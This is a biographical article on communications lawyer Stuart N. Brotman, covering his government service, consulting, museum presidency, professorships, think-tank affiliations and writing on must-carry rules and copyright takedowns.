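# Stuart N. Brotman: communications lawyer, professor and policy writer

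## Education, government service, law practice and consulting

Stuart N. Brotman is an American communications lawyer who has worked in government, consulting, law firms, a museum and several universities. His field is the law and policy of broadcasting, cable television, telephones and, later, the internet. His legal treatise for practitioners, *Communications Law and Practice*, first appeared in 1995. In 2016 he took up an endowed professorship at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville.

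Two federal agencies come up repeatedly in Brotman's career. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is the independent agency that regulates broadcasting, cable, telephone and wireless services. It issues licences, including those for television stations, and writes rules that bind private companies. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advises the president on communications policy and manages the radio frequencies that federal agencies such as the Coast Guard use. NTIA cannot order a telephone company to do anything. Its influence comes from arguing the administration's case to Congress, the FCC and the public.

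Most of the detail about Brotman's early career comes from Brotman himself. His *Comments to the US Department of Commerce Internet Policy Task Force* (2014), a filing on copyright policy, has a long curriculum vitae as an appendix. A shorter CV, *Stuart N. Brotman* (2017), comes from Brookings, the Washington think tank where he was a nonresident senior fellow, meaning that he wrote under its name while employed elsewhere. Journalists and other institutions covered his museum presidency of 2004 and 2005 much more closely than anything before it.

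### Education and admission to the bar

Brotman earned a B.S. summa cum laude from Northwestern University, with majors in communication studies and mass media and a minor in sociology. He also studied international and comparative broadcasting in London as a visiting student. He earned a master's degree from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, with a specialisation in communications regulation and policy, and a law degree from the University of California, Berkeley. He later received professional certificates from Harvard Law School in negotiation and mediation, subjects that recur in his writing on how agencies make policy.

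As a law student, Brotman was note and comment editor of the *California Law Review* and book review editor of the *Federal Communications Law Journal*. Students run most American law reviews, and an editorship is a common sign of academic standing.

Neither CV dates Brotman's degrees, but his bar admissions help to place them. According to Brookings, he was admitted in California in 1978, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit in 1979 and the US Supreme Court in 2012. The D.C. Circuit hears many of the challenges to FCC decisions, so admission there was a natural step for a communications lawyer in Washington. He was publishing in the field before he qualified. The earliest dated article in Brotman, from autumn 1975, is about how public interest communications lawyers might finance themselves.

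In *Stuart Brotman*, the Syndeo Institute's oral history for the cable industry's archive, he recalls becoming interested in cable television in Wisconsin and reading *The Wired Nation*, an influential book on cable's future. He also discusses an article he wrote in law school about the HBO case, in which a court ruled that the FCC could not regulate pay television.

### NTIA, 1978 to 1981

The Carter administration created NTIA in 1978 by combining a White House telecommunications office with one in the Commerce Department. Its first head was Henry Geller, Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Communications and Information. Carter's *Department of Commerce Nomination of Henry Geller* describes a career spent largely at the FCC, where Geller was general counsel from 1964 to 1970 and then special assistant to the chairman until 1973. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Henry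 Geller*, he was at NTIA from 1978 to 1981 and served as Carter's chief adviser on telecommunications policy.

Brotman knew Geller before working for him. TVNewsCheck's obituary *Former FCC, NTIA Official Henry Geller Dies* identifies Brotman as a colleague of Geller's at the Aspen Institute and at the National News Council, a body that heard complaints about the press, and later as "his special assistant at NTIA". They also co-wrote a book chapter on electronic alternatives to the post, published in the year Brotman joined the agency. Their earlier connection probably explains how Brotman, who joined the California bar only in 1978, came to work directly for the head of a new federal agency.

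Sources differ on Brotman's title at NTIA. His 2014 CV lists it as Special Assistant to the Assistant Secretary but describes the work as "Chief of Staff to the President's principal adviser on communications policy". In the body of the same filing, he calls himself NTIA's Chief of Staff. FedArb's *Stuart N. Brotman, Esq* (2023), a biography from a private arbitration company, first uses "Chief of Staff" as a title and mentions "Special Assistant" only later. The Museum of Television & Radio (2004), announcing his appointment there, described him as special assistant to the president's principal communications policy adviser, and the Geller obituary also uses "special assistant".

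Geller's office, his dates and Brotman's position as his special assistant all have support outside Brotman's CVs. "Chief of Staff" comes from Brotman's own filing and the later biography. It may well describe his work fairly, since a special assistant in a small, new agency can easily end up coordinating the whole office, but it is safer to treat it as a description of the role than as the formal title. The phrase about the president's adviser can also mislead, because the adviser was Geller and Brotman's post was in the Commerce Department. Next TV's *Brotman Out At Museum of TV & Radio*, a trade report from 2005, blurs this distinction by calling NTIA the White House's main arm for communications policy.

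In his filing, Brotman lists legal and policy work on broadcasting, cable, common carriers (companies, such as telephone companies, that must serve all customers on equal terms), copyright, antitrust, public broadcasting, regulatory reform and legislation. He also acted as liaison to the White House, Congress, the FCC, the Justice Department, industry, universities and the press. He calls the outreach to academics "especially fruitful" for the competition and deregulation policies that NTIA was then developing. FedArb credits him with helping to develop early models for telecommunications convergence, the merging of once separate telephone, cable and broadcast services.

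In February 1979 the trade magazine Broadcasting (1979) ran a special report on Geller as head of "the new NTIA", describing him as a restless source of policy ideas and a teacher to a generation of public interest lawyers. Two months later Broadcasting (1979) reported from the broadcasters' convention in Dallas that there was "much skepticism" about NTIA's idea of retransmission consent, which would require a cable system to get permission before carrying a broadcaster's programmes. Cable operators then relied on a compulsory licence, which let them use copyrighted work without the owner's consent for a fee set by law. Brotman wrote about the question in 1980, while still at NTIA. It is hard to say how much of the agency's position was his own work, because the trade coverage centres on Geller.

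### Later public appointments

The professional section of Brotman's 2014 CV lists only one government job, at NTIA. His other public roles were part-time or advisory, and FedArb lists three of them. The Library of Congress appointed him to the Copyright Arbitration Royalty Panel, the State Department appointed him for two terms to its Advisory Committee on International Communications and Information Policy, and he chaired the legal jurisdiction subcommittee of a President's Task Force on Electronic Postal Policy.

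Brotman's appointment to the royalty panel has the firmest dates, which Brookings gives as 1994 to 1998. Congress had replaced a standing royalty tribunal with arbitration panels in 1993. Their tasks included settling disputes over the copyright fees that cable companies paid under the compulsory licence. FedArb describes Brotman as an inaugural appointee and one of 50 experts the Library of Congress chose for this work. That puts him in the pool of arbitrators, but FedArb does not name any proceeding that he decided.

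FedArb gives no dates for the State Department committee or the postal task force. The postal work may date from the late 1970s, when Brotman and Geller were writing about electronic mail, but that is only a guess based on the topic.

FedArb credits Brotman with service in "four Presidential Administrations on a bipartisan basis", while an earlier biography put the number at three. The Carter administration clearly counts as one. The royalty panel could count as a second, since Bill Clinton was president throughout 1994 to 1998, but only loosely, because the Library of Congress belongs to the legislative branch. Carter and Clinton were both Democrats, so the "bipartisan" description, like any third or fourth administration, must rest on the undated appointments.

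Brotman's 2017 CV lists more than thirty affiliations, down to judging a prize at Harvard Law School in 1998, but not the State Department committee. If he joined the committee after 2017 and served his two terms under two different presidents, the total would come to four administrations, which would also explain why the count rises from three to four between biographies. But he may have left the committee off the list. The claim is possible if "served in" covers advisory seats held alongside other work. Only his service in the Carter administration is established as full-time.

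Brotman has also advised the government of Qatar. Brookings lists him on the steering committee for the country's national broadband plan in 2012 and 2013, when he was teaching at Northwestern's campus there.

### Consulting, law firms and arbitration

After leaving NTIA in 1981, Brotman became president of Communication Strategies Incorporated in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In his 2014 CV, he describes it as a research, planning and venture development firm for new communication technologies that also offered regulatory analysis and government relations. In 1984 he moved to Stuart N. Brotman Communications in nearby Lexington. He lists himself as its president from 1984 to 2004 and again from 2005.

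Some press accounts date Brotman's second firm, Stuart N. Brotman Communications, to 1981, three years too early. The mistake can be traced to a 2004 announcement from the Museum of Television & Radio, which named the firm as his latest employer and said in the next sentence that he had advised executives "since 1981". That is true if it covers both companies. The following year, Next TV treated the two firms as one, reporting that he had run Stuart N. Brotman Communications since 1981. His CV and FedArb both give 1984.

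The consulting covered business strategy, finance, regulation, operations, management training and due diligence, the checks that a buyer or investor makes before a deal. In the 2014 CV, Brotman describes his clients only by type: broadcasters, cable operators, telephone companies, film exhibitors, investment banks, newspaper publishers and professional sports teams. FedArb names Rolls Royce, AT&T and MCI, a long-distance telephone company that competed with AT&T. It mentions negotiations over cellular licences and, for Rolls Royce, work on data protection across borders. It also reports clients in more than 30 countries, mergers and acquisitions worth a total of $150 billion, and litigation involving over $2 billion in damage claims.

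These names and figures come from FedArb's biography. They lack public confirmation, which is not surprising because consulting work is usually confidential. The totals reflect the size of the deals, so a consultant who advised on one regulatory question in a $50 billion merger could count the full $50 billion. FedArb does not list the deals or explain Brotman's part in them.

From 1992 to 1995 Brotman was also counsel at Winthrop, Stimson, Putnam & Roberts. At an American law firm, "counsel" usually means a senior lawyer who is neither a partner nor a junior associate. He founded the firm's communications, information and entertainment practice group, and his CV lists the post with offices in New York, Washington, London, Brussels and Tokyo. In the same years he chaired the American Bar Association's committee on international communications. He was then counsel at Morrison & Foerster, in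 San Francisco and Washington, in 1995 and 1996. The dates for his consulting firm cover both appointments, and he was also teaching law part-time, so he seems to have taken on the law firm work in addition to his consulting.

More recently, he has taken up dispute resolution. According to Brookings, he has been an arbitrator and mediator for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents, trademarks and copyright, since 2013. FedArb also offers him as an arbitrator in areas including telecommunications, copyright, sports and cybersecurity. The biography does not include the number of cases he has heard for either body.

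### The Museum of Television & Radio, 2004 to 2005

Brotman interrupted his consulting only once, to run the Museum of Television & Radio. William S. Paley, the founder of CBS, had set up the museum in New York in the mid-1970s to collect programmes and advertisements and let the public watch and hear them. A second site opened in Beverly Hills in 1996. Robert M. Batscha, the museum's president since 1981, died on 4 July 2003, aged 58. The Los Angeles Times' *Robert M. Batscha, 58; Led Museum of TV & Radio* reported that his sudden death surprised many people connected with the museum. The chairman, Frank A. Bennack Jr., promised to take a more active role until the board found a successor.

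The board named Brotman on 17 February 2004, and he started on 1 March. TVWeek's *News Briefs* (2004) repeated Bennack's phrase "very exhaustive and thorough search". Next TV later called it a year-long search following Batscha's death, but that cannot be right, because Batscha died little more than seven months before the announcement.

Next TV recalled that he planned to add more programmes from other countries to the library and to use digital technology to open the collection to more people. The Museum of Television & Radio's *2004 Annual Report* lists three events he moderated in May and June 2004: the annual Paley lecture with the producer Dick Wolf, a discussion of the Al Jazeera documentary *Control Room*, and the premiere of a courtroom drama. That August he announced five new members of the Los Angeles board, including Wolf, in the museum's *Jeff Gaspin, James Packer, Harry Sloan,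 Anne Sweeney, and Dick Wolf Join* (2004).

Brotman's 2014 CV gives figures for the institution's size. Most of them can be checked against the 2004 report and the Museum of Television & Radio's *2005 Annual Report*.

| | Museum of Television & Radio, 2004 | Museum of Television & Radio, 2005 | Brotman, 2014 CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.1 million | $19.7 million | – |
| Operating expenses before depreciation | $15.4 million | $16.1 million | $16 million budget |
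| Total net assets | $101.0 million | $102.2 million | – |
| Permanently restricted assets | $61.8 million | $62.7 million | $60 million endowment |
| Collection | over 100,000 programmes and advertisements | over 120,000 programmes and advertisements | 140,000 programmes and 11,000 commercials |
| Staff | – | – | 140 |

The budget and endowment figures match well. The collection figure is too high for his time there and was probably a later count. His title also differs slightly. The museum announced him as president and listed him that way in its 2004 report, but his title is "President and CEO" on Brotman's CV. The museum used the longer title for his successor.

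Brotman resigned in June 2005, after 15 months. The trade paper Next TV noted that the museum had held its annual dinner, in honour of the entertainer Merv Griffin, only two weeks earlier. It wrote that Brotman, with his academic background, had "seemed a strange fit" for a job among television and Hollywood celebrities, but did not explain why he left. ArtsJournal, a digest of arts news, reported that the museum had accepted its president's resignation and laid off a dozen employees as it tried to cope with fiscal problems going back several years. If the museum still had about 140 employees, it laid off roughly one in twelve.

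The museum's accounts show mild strain. Revenue in 2004 exceeded operating expenses by about $1.7 million, but depreciation of $2.3 million left a shortfall of about $0.6 million. More than $60 million of the museum's $101 million in net assets was permanently restricted, meaning that donors did not allow it to spend the principal. A museum in that position can have large assets and still struggle to pay its staff. In 2005, it had a surplus of about $1.2 million after depreciation. ArtsJournal traced the problems back several years, so at least some of them must predate Brotman, who arrived in March 2004.

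None of these reports gives a reason for Brotman's resignation. ArtsJournal mentioned it together with the layoffs and the fiscal problems, but did not say whether he left because of the finances. Bennack's letter in the 2005 annual report mentions neither the resignation nor the layoffs.

The presidency stayed vacant into the following year. On 11 January 2006 the museum chose Pat Mitchell, then head of the Public Broadcasting Service. The Museum of Television & Radio's *Pat Mitchell Appointed President & Chief Executive Officer* (2006) gave her starting date as 15 March. Christy Carpenter, who ran the museum's industry forums, became chief operating officer, a new position. TVWeek's *PBS's Mitchell to Head Museum of Television & Radio* (2006) described Mitchell as filling the vacancy left by Brotman's "abrupt departure".

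The museum continued its digital plans after Brotman returned to his consulting firm in 2005. It had begun moving its collection from videotape to digital storage that year, and in TVWeek's *Museum Moves Toward 'All-Digital' Goal* (2006) Bennack spoke of becoming "all-digital" and of using the internet to reach people who would never visit either building. The museum has since become the Paley Center for Media, and Next TV's *Stuart N. Brotman* adds that name in brackets when it introduces him as the museum's former president.

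## University professorships and research fellowships

For about 25 years, Brotman taught alongside his consulting and law firm work. He got his first permanent university job in 2016, at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. He also held several fellowships at research centres and think tanks. The table lists his main teaching posts, with dates and subjects from his 2014 and 2017 CVs.

| Institution | Post | Dates | Subjects |
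|---|---|---|---|
| Boston University School of Law | Adjunct associate professor | 1990–98 | Entertainment law |
| Fletcher School, Tufts University | Adjunct professor of international law | 1990–97 | International communications law and policy |
| Harvard Law School | Lecturer on law, research fellow and other titles | 1997–2004, 2005–07, from 2010 | Entertainment and media law; communications law and policy |
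| University of Helsinki | Fulbright-Nokia Distinguished Chair | 2012–13 | Comparative broadband policy |
| Northwestern University in Qatar | Professor of communication in residence | 2012–13 | Media law, policy and ethics; global broadband development; internet governance; digital entrepreneurship |
| University of Tennessee, Knoxville | Tenured endowed professor | from 2016 | Political communication; big data and public diplomacy; media and journalism leadership; the communications policy process |

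### Adjunct and visiting posts

Brotman was an adjunct professor at Boston University and at the Fletcher School, Tufts University's graduate school of international affairs. Adjunct professors teach part-time, without tenure, and often also work in their field. The American Law Institute's member profile of Brotman calls the Fletcher post a "professorial-level faculty appointment", which fairly describes its rank but omits that it was an adjunct position.

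At Boston University, Brotman taught a seminar for law students specialising in intellectual property and co-directed a joint degree in law and communication. In his 2014 filing, he calls the seminar the only advanced entertainment law seminar in the United States. Confirming this would require checking the course lists of every American law school and deciding what counts as advanced.

Brotman was a lecturer on law at Harvard Law School, a title the school gives to practitioners and others who teach a course without joining the permanent faculty. His 2014 CV lists three separate periods there. The first break coincides with his museum presidency, and the second runs from 2007 to 2010. His 2017 CV from Brookings shows no breaks and lists only "1997–".

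In early 2014 he was teaching entertainment and media law to Harvard students at every level from the basic law degree to the doctorate, and supervising master's theses. He also gave an annual lecture at Stanford Law School as part of an exchange, and from 2010 to 2015 he taught intellectual property strategy to executives at Harvard Business School. His Harvard teaching had probably ended by July 2020, since the Media Institute's *Will Coordinate Program Activities of Institute's New Digital Media Center* (2020) lists Tennessee and the Stanford lectures, but not Harvard, as his current teaching.

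From 2005 to 2007, after he left the museum, Brotman was a research fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society and a visiting scholar in comparative media studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His CVs list these as two separate appointments that overlapped. Several biographies call him "the first concurrent fellow in digital media at Harvard and MIT", which sounds like a joint fellowship.

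Brotman taught for fixed terms as a visiting professor at Ball State University in Indiana in spring 2010, and in Helsinki and Qatar in 2012–13. His Helsinki "chair" was an award for a visiting American scholar under the Fulbright programme, the US government's academic exchange scheme. In Qatar he taught at the Doha campus of Northwestern, his undergraduate university. Both CVs date the two posts to the same academic year without giving months, so he presumably split the year between them.

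### The claim to be first at Harvard

Brotman's biographies often state that he was the first person to teach telecommunications law at Harvard Law School. The school's news item *Brotman appointed to U.S. Advisory Committee on International Communications and Information Policy* supports a version of this claim, calling him "the first person ever appointed to the HLS faculty to teach telecommunications". The item is undated but was written after he taught there in autumn 2010.

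The school published the claim on its own website, which gives it some credibility. But it appears in a closing summary of his career, alongside his consulting firm, degrees and 300 articles, and Brotman may well have supplied the material. The item gives no history of the school's earlier courses.

Harvard describes Brotman as the first person it *appointed* to teach telecommunications law, while FedArb, in its 2023 biography, calls him the first faculty member to *teach* it there. Harvard's narrower wording is the better one to use, because a professor hired for antitrust or administrative law could have taught a course on telephone regulation before 1997. That would make FedArb's claim false but not Harvard's.

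A second claim, that he was Harvard Law School's first visiting professor of entertainment and media law, has less support. The news item describes him as the school's first *research fellow* in that field and a lecturer on law. His 2014 CV lists "Visiting Expert" but no visiting professorship, while his 2017 CV lists "Visiting Professor of Law". Either Harvard gave him the title between 2014 and 2017, or he changed the description of an older post.

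The Harvard item also helps to date his appointment to the State Department's 43-member advisory committee on international communications. The department appointed him soon after the autumn 2010 term, during the Obama administration, when Philip Verveer was its coordinator for international communications. The committee is missing from his 2017 CV, but not because he was first appointed after that year. The word "bipartisan" in his biographies implies that he also served a Republican administration, but the three identified so far, under Carter, Clinton and Obama, were all Democratic.

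### The University of Tennessee

Brotman received tenure at the University of Tennessee along with his appointment as the first Howard Distinguished Endowed Professor of Media Management and Law, in what was then the School of Journalism and Electronic Media.

The money for Brotman's professorship came from Larry Patrick, a Tennessee graduate and broker who had handled more than $7.5 billion in sales of radio and television stations. Patrick gave $1 million in honour of Herb Howard, a retired professor of broadcasting, according to TNJN's student news report *UT college gets largest cash gift in its history to form professorship*. He also planned to leave $5 million in his will, which the college would combine with the first gift to create a full endowed chair. Brotman's post is sometimes called the Howard chair, but "professorship" is more accurate.

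Brotman held a second professorship at the same time, named in honour of Alvin and Sally Beaman. It was in "Communication and Information" in 2016 and 2017, in "Journalism and Electronic Media" in 2019 and 2020, and later in "Journalism and Media Law, Enterprise, and Leadership". The American Law Institute profile calls this last appointment "the only one of its kind in the world", which is probably true but means little because the title is so specific.

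While Brotman was teaching at Tennessee, the State Department selected him to develop five semester-long graduate seminars for its Diplomacy Lab, in which university students research foreign policy questions that the department proposes. He ran these through the university's Howard H. Baker Jr. Center for Public Policy. He also directed graduate seminars on political communication during the 2016 and 2018 elections, using the college's Adam Brown Social Media Command Center, a facility for tracking social media posts. The subjects fit his background, since he had studied communication before law and had been an international communications adviser to the State Department.

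Brotman's Howard professorship almost certainly ended in 2022. His American Law Institute profile and FedArb's 2023 biography both date it to 2016–22 and list the Beaman professorship as current. A shorter biography that FedArb issued in April 2026 lists the Howard professorship with no end date and omits the Beaman one. It is weaker evidence because it gives no dates, and FedArb may have reused an old file, since the foot of the page has the same "9-19-23" stamp as the longer biography.

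The Beaman title is harder to confirm for 2026. The American Law Institute profile calls Brotman a Distinguished Fellow of The Media Institute, a think tank that gave him a higher title in September 2023, so the profile probably dates from then or earlier. In August 2024, The Media Institute's *Researcher and Author Recognized for Contributions to Digital Media Field* (2024) called him a tenured "Professor of Journalism and Media" but did not mention a named professorship. FedArb still described him as a "tenured university professor" in April 2026, so he was most likely still a tenured professor at Tennessee that spring. The Beaman professorship is his last known named post, but the evidence for it stops in 2023.

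### Academic honours

Brotman has two lifetime achievement awards from the Broadcast Education Association, which represents people who teach and research electronic media. Its law and policy division gave him the first in 2014, and the second, in 2016, was for scholarship. According to the association's *2016 BEA Lifetime Achievement in Scholarship Presented to Professor Stuart N. Brotman*, the scholarship award requires extensive publication in books and leading journals over at least twenty years. Brotman received it in Las Vegas that April and gave a talk on how to produce communications scholarship that is useful to policymakers.

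He is also an elected member of the American Law Institute, an association of judges, practising lawyers and law professors best known for its Restatements. These set out the principles of American law in areas such as contracts, and courts often cite them. Unlike his broadcasting awards, which come from his own field, membership is a mark of standing in the legal profession generally. His membership does not appear in his 2017 CV or FedArb's 2023 biography, but The Media Institute mentioned it in August 2024, so he was probably elected fairly recently.

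In 2000 Brotman became an Eisenhower Fellow, on an international exchange programme for mid-career professionals. According to FedArb, he was based in Budapest and was the programme's first American fellow in telecommunications.

### Annenberg, Brookings and the Wilson Center

Brotman's first long think-tank appointment was as a senior fellow at Northwestern University's Annenberg Washington Program in Communications Policy Studies, from 1988 to 1994. Newton Minow, a former chairman of the FCC, headed the Annenberg Program. Brotman designed and directed a research programme on negotiation in communications policymaking, focused on how the parties to a dispute could narrow their differences and reach a consensus. He also directed winter workshops for university teachers.

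Brookings made him a nonresident senior fellow in 2014. He belonged to its Center for Technology Innovation, part of the Governance Studies programme, and wrote mainly about broadband and internet policy. He kept the post when he went to Tennessee.

Brookings now calls him a "former non-resident senior fellow" but gives no end date. Its biography still introduces him as the Howard professor, so Brookings probably wrote it before that appointment ended in 2022. His 2017 CV lists the Brookings fellowship as current. He therefore probably left between 2017 and 2022, and perhaps by July 2020, when The Media Institute announced his new fellowship there and did not mention Brookings among his posts.

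Brotman spent the 2019–20 academic year in Washington as a residential fellow at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars. He told InsideSources in 2019 that selection was competitive and that the 17 fellows worked among about 300 active researchers. The other fellows that year included historians, political scientists, a former nuclear regulator and a diplomatic correspondent of the New York Times. According to his American Law Institute profile, Brotman was the first Tennessee faculty member to hold a residential fellowship there.

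Brotman joined the Science and Technology Innovation Program at the Wilson Center, which announced his project as "U.S. Digital Data Privacy Protection at the Crossroads". According to its subtitle, the project aimed for a practical national policy and a body of law to support it. In an interview for the Wilson Center's *Digital Privacy at a Crossroads*, he discussed how new technology and better federal and state policies could help close what he called the "digital trust" gap. When the fellowship ended in summer 2020, he was finishing a book based on it.

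### The Media Institute and the Internet Innovation Alliance

Brotman's longest think-tank connection is with The Media Institute, a nonprofit near Washington that works on communications policy and First Amendment protections for speech and the press. The Institute dates the connection to 2015, when it published his study comparing broadband across countries, but his CV lists him on the advisory council of its internet freedom programme in 2014.

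He joined the Institute's First Amendment Advisory Council in 2019. In July 2020 the Institute made him its first Distinguished Fellow, to coordinate the programme of its new Digital Media Center. It promoted him to Distinguished Senior Fellow in September 2023 and named him its first "Digital Media Laureate" in August 2024. The first two posts came with defined work, but the laureate title is an honour from an organisation he already worked with, so it is weaker evidence of outside recognition than the broadcasting awards.

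The Media Institute relies on contributions from individuals, companies, associations and foundations, and takes no government money. Its funding statement names no donors. Its *Board of Trustees* page lists executives and lawyers from Paramount, Verizon, the broadcaster TEGNA, NPR and LG Electronics among the trustees, though their employers are not necessarily donors.

SourceWatch's *The Media Institute*, an openly critical wiki article, quotes a 2007 report in the trade magazine Broadcasting & Cable that described the Institute as "supported by major media companies". The magazine named Verizon and the satellite broadcaster DirecTV as new sponsors and the cable industry's main trade association as a returning one. SourceWatch also lists Viacom, Time Warner, NBC Universal, News Corp, Tribune and Gannett as backers. It traces some of the Institute's early money to the conservative philanthropist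 Richard Mellon Scaife, who supplied about 15 per cent of the budget in 1981, and reports grants from the tobacco company Philip Morris in the 1990s. This evidence is too old to show who funds the Institute now, but it shows that the Institute has long had corporate support.

This matters for Brotman because some of the companies had a direct stake in his subject. In 2007 the Institute opposed net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking, slowing or favouring particular lawful traffic. It told the FCC that no problem with the openness of the internet required regulation. Such rules would bind Verizon, which was by then a sponsor. Readers of Brotman's broadband work for the Institute should know this, though none of it shows that a sponsor shaped anything he wrote.

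The Internet Innovation Alliance, a group that campaigns for wider broadband access, has even closer ties to one company. Brotman's CV lists him as one of its "Broadband Ambassadors" from 2011. Connected Nation, a broadband organisation whose chief executive was also an ambassador, described the ambassadors as internet executives and academics who would regularly speak about the value of universal broadband. Brotman lists the role under affiliations rather than professional posts, which suggests it was honorary.

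AT&T was a founding member of the Alliance, as Converge Digest reported when the group began. Next TV's *Boucher to Be Honorary Chair of Internet Innovation Alliance* later described it as a group of companies building broadband networks, including AT&T and the equipment makers Corning and Alcatel-Lucent. *Dark Money* (2013), from Stop the Cap, a consumer advocacy site that campaigns against AT&T's policies, called the company the Alliance's "principal backer" but gave no breakdown of the group's budget. SourceWatch's *Internet Innovation Alliance* puts the group's lobbying expenses at $300,000 a year in 2005 and 2006 and lists dozens of members, including both companies and nonprofits.

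In 2004, according to SourceWatch, the Alliance supported net neutrality and attacked SBC Communications, a regional telephone company, for planning to charge internet telephone services. SBC bought AT&T the following year and took its name. But by 2017, when the FCC was preparing to repeal its net neutrality rules, the Alliance's position "mirrored" AT&T's, according to Next TV's *IIA Joins AT&T in Non-Title II Internet Action Day Advocacy*. Both wanted Congress to pass a law protecting an open internet without the telephone-style regulation the FCC had imposed on broadband providers in 2015.

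## Writing on communications regulation, copyright and broadband

Brotman's longest-running work is *Communications Law and Practice*, a treatise he first published in 1995 with Law Journal Press. Practising lawyers use such a treatise to find the current rules and the cases behind them, so it has to keep up with the law. It needed updating almost at once, because in February 1996 Congress passed the Telecommunications Act, which let telephone and cable companies enter each other's markets and was the largest rewrite of American communications law since 1934. Brotman updates the treatise twice a year, and Brookings still listed it as continuing in 2017.

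Brotman had written or edited four books, according to accounts from 2004 and 2005 and his CVs from 2014 and 2017. He wrote the treatise and *Broadcasters Can Negotiate Anything* (1988), which the broadcasters' trade association published. He edited *The Telecommunications Deregulation Sourcebook* (1987) and *Telephone Company and Cable Television Competition* (1990). A more recent profile credits him with over 50 books, "including multiple editions". The higher figure probably counts updates to the treatise as editions, since two a year from 1995 come to about 50 by 2020. His new books since 2017 can account for only a small part of the difference.

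Most of the other publications on his CVs are short pieces for newspapers and trade magazines. His main proposals for changing how the government makes communications policy are in a smaller group of law journal articles, most of them from 1977 to 1990.

### Negotiation and the must-carry rules

Brotman's law school article on the HBO case (*California Law Review*, 1977) was about ex parte contacts, which are private conversations between regulators and interested parties while a rule is pending. The D.C. Circuit had criticised the FCC for holding many such conversations while writing its pay television rules. Later that year the same court was more lenient in a case about children's television, where the FCC had dropped proposed rules after broadcasters privately agreed to limit advertising. Both cases raised the question of how an agency can bargain with an industry without excluding everyone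 else.

He returned to the problem ten years later at the Annenberg Program. His paper *Communications Policy-Making at the FCC* (1988), which Annenberg first issued in 1987, covers the agency's past and possible future use of negotiation. He also wrote about a 1978 agreement that telephone companies had negotiated with the FCC's encouragement. It set what MCI and other new long-distance companies would pay to use local telephone networks.

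Brotman favoured negotiated rulemaking. Normally an agency publishes a proposed rule, collects written comments and issues a final version, which the losing parties then challenge in court. Each side has good reason to take an extreme position in its comments. In a negotiated rulemaking, the agency first brings together representatives of the affected groups, usually with a neutral mediator. If they agree on a text, the agency publishes it as the proposed rule, and the public can still comment. The hope is that groups that helped write a rule will not sue over it.

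Brotman's main example was must-carry, the requirement that cable systems carry local television stations. In "The Curious Case of the Must-Carry Rules," a 1988 article in the *Federal Communications Law Journal*, he proposed negotiated rulemaking as the way out of what the subtitle calls an "endless policy loop."

The FCC had first imposed must-carry in the 1960s. The reasoning, Brotman explained in his interview for Syndeo Institute, was that the government had licensed stations to serve local communities, so a cable system in the same community should carry them. A system with 36 channels in a large city might have to give up ten or fifteen of them to local stations, with no revenue in return.

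The D.C. Circuit struck down the rules in 1985, in a case brought by Quincy Cable TV, because they violated the First Amendment. The FCC wrote a narrower version in 1986, and the court struck that down too in *Century Communications Corporation* (1987), in an opinion by Chief Judge Wald. The Supreme Court declined to hear the broadcasters' appeal in 1988, but the stations still wanted protection.

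Negotiation could have helped with practical questions, such as how many channels a small system should set aside, but it is harder to see how it could have solved the constitutional one. The court rejected the 1986 rules even though they drew on a compromise between the main broadcasting and cable associations. An association's agreement does not prevent individual cable companies, such as Quincy and Century, from suing. Cable networks such as CNN also had a strong reason to object, because they stood to lose channel space to local stations, and a bargain between broadcasters and cable operators would have left them out.

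Congress eventually settled the matter with the Cable Act of 1992. Under the act, each commercial station chooses every three years between requiring local cable systems to carry it without payment and opting for retransmission consent, which lets it refuse carriage until the cable company agrees to terms. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Must Carry Rules*, popular network affiliates usually sought a fee, while unaffiliated stations chose guaranteed carriage. The carriage obligation also varied with the size of the cable system.

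Turner Broadcasting, which owned several cable networks, challenged the law. In 1994 the Supreme Court decided that must-carry did not favour particular content, which made it easier to defend, but sent the case back for more evidence that local stations needed help. An FCC order that November kept the rules in force in the meantime. The Court upheld them five to four in 1997, relying heavily on evidence gathered by Congress that the FCC had lacked in both of its defeats. The choice Congress created in 1992 still applied in late 2025, according to Truth on the Market's *Affiliates vs Networks* (2025).

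The 1992 law did lead to much negotiation, but it was private and over money. Brotman advised the cable industry to refuse cash payments and offer channel space for new networks instead. He credits this approach with the creation of FX, ESPN2, CNBC and Fox News, but CNBC doesn't belong on the list because it had been on the air since 1989. The channel NBC obtained through these deals was America's Talking, which later became MSNBC.

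Refusing to pay broadcasters for their signals worked only for a while. In *Intersecting Points in Parallel Lines* (2020), Brotman reported that broadcasters expected $11.72 billion in retransmission fees for 2019, or 35 per cent of their revenue. Stations now withdraw their signals when talks fail, and viewers lose the channel until the companies reach a deal. By 2018 he thought Congress had combined two incompatible ideas, and he wanted it to review the system every few years.

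### Takedown notices and the academic seat at the table

In 2014 comments to the Commerce Department, Brotman applied the idea of negotiation outside formal rulemaking. The department planned a multi-stakeholder process, in which government, companies, civil society and academics work out standards together. Unlike a negotiated rulemaking, such a process usually ends in voluntary commitments.

Brotman wrote about the notice-and-takedown system in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A copyright owner who finds an infringing copy online sends a notice to the company hosting or linking to it. If the company removes the material promptly, it avoids liability for damages. Brotman cited figures showing that requests to Google rose from 0.29 per second (about 25,000 a day) in September 2011 to 8.76 per second (more than 750,000 a day) two years later.

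He wanted researchers to find out why. Owners might have been policing their work more strictly, the technology for finding copies might have improved, or people might have been posting more copyrighted material. A shorter takedown deadline or a better notice form could help with one of these causes but not another. He did not ask how many notices were mistaken, which is just as important for anyone whose lawful work is removed.

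The participants the department had named included rights holders, consumer representatives and companies that identify infringing content, but not academics. Brotman argued that it should explicitly include academics, as NTIA had done in its work on consumer privacy, and that it should look well beyond copyright professors. Engineers understand filters and digital watermarks. Journalism and arts schools train people who will make a living from copyrighted work. Teachers see every day how students share and download files.

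The proposal treats academics as both a source of neutral evidence and a group with its own interests. Brotman acknowledged that universities produce, distribute and consume copyrighted material. They also run networks and receive takedown notices, so the position a university's lawyers take might be quite different from its researchers' findings. The process ended in April 2015 with a voluntary list of good and bad practices for sending and handling notices, without changing the law.

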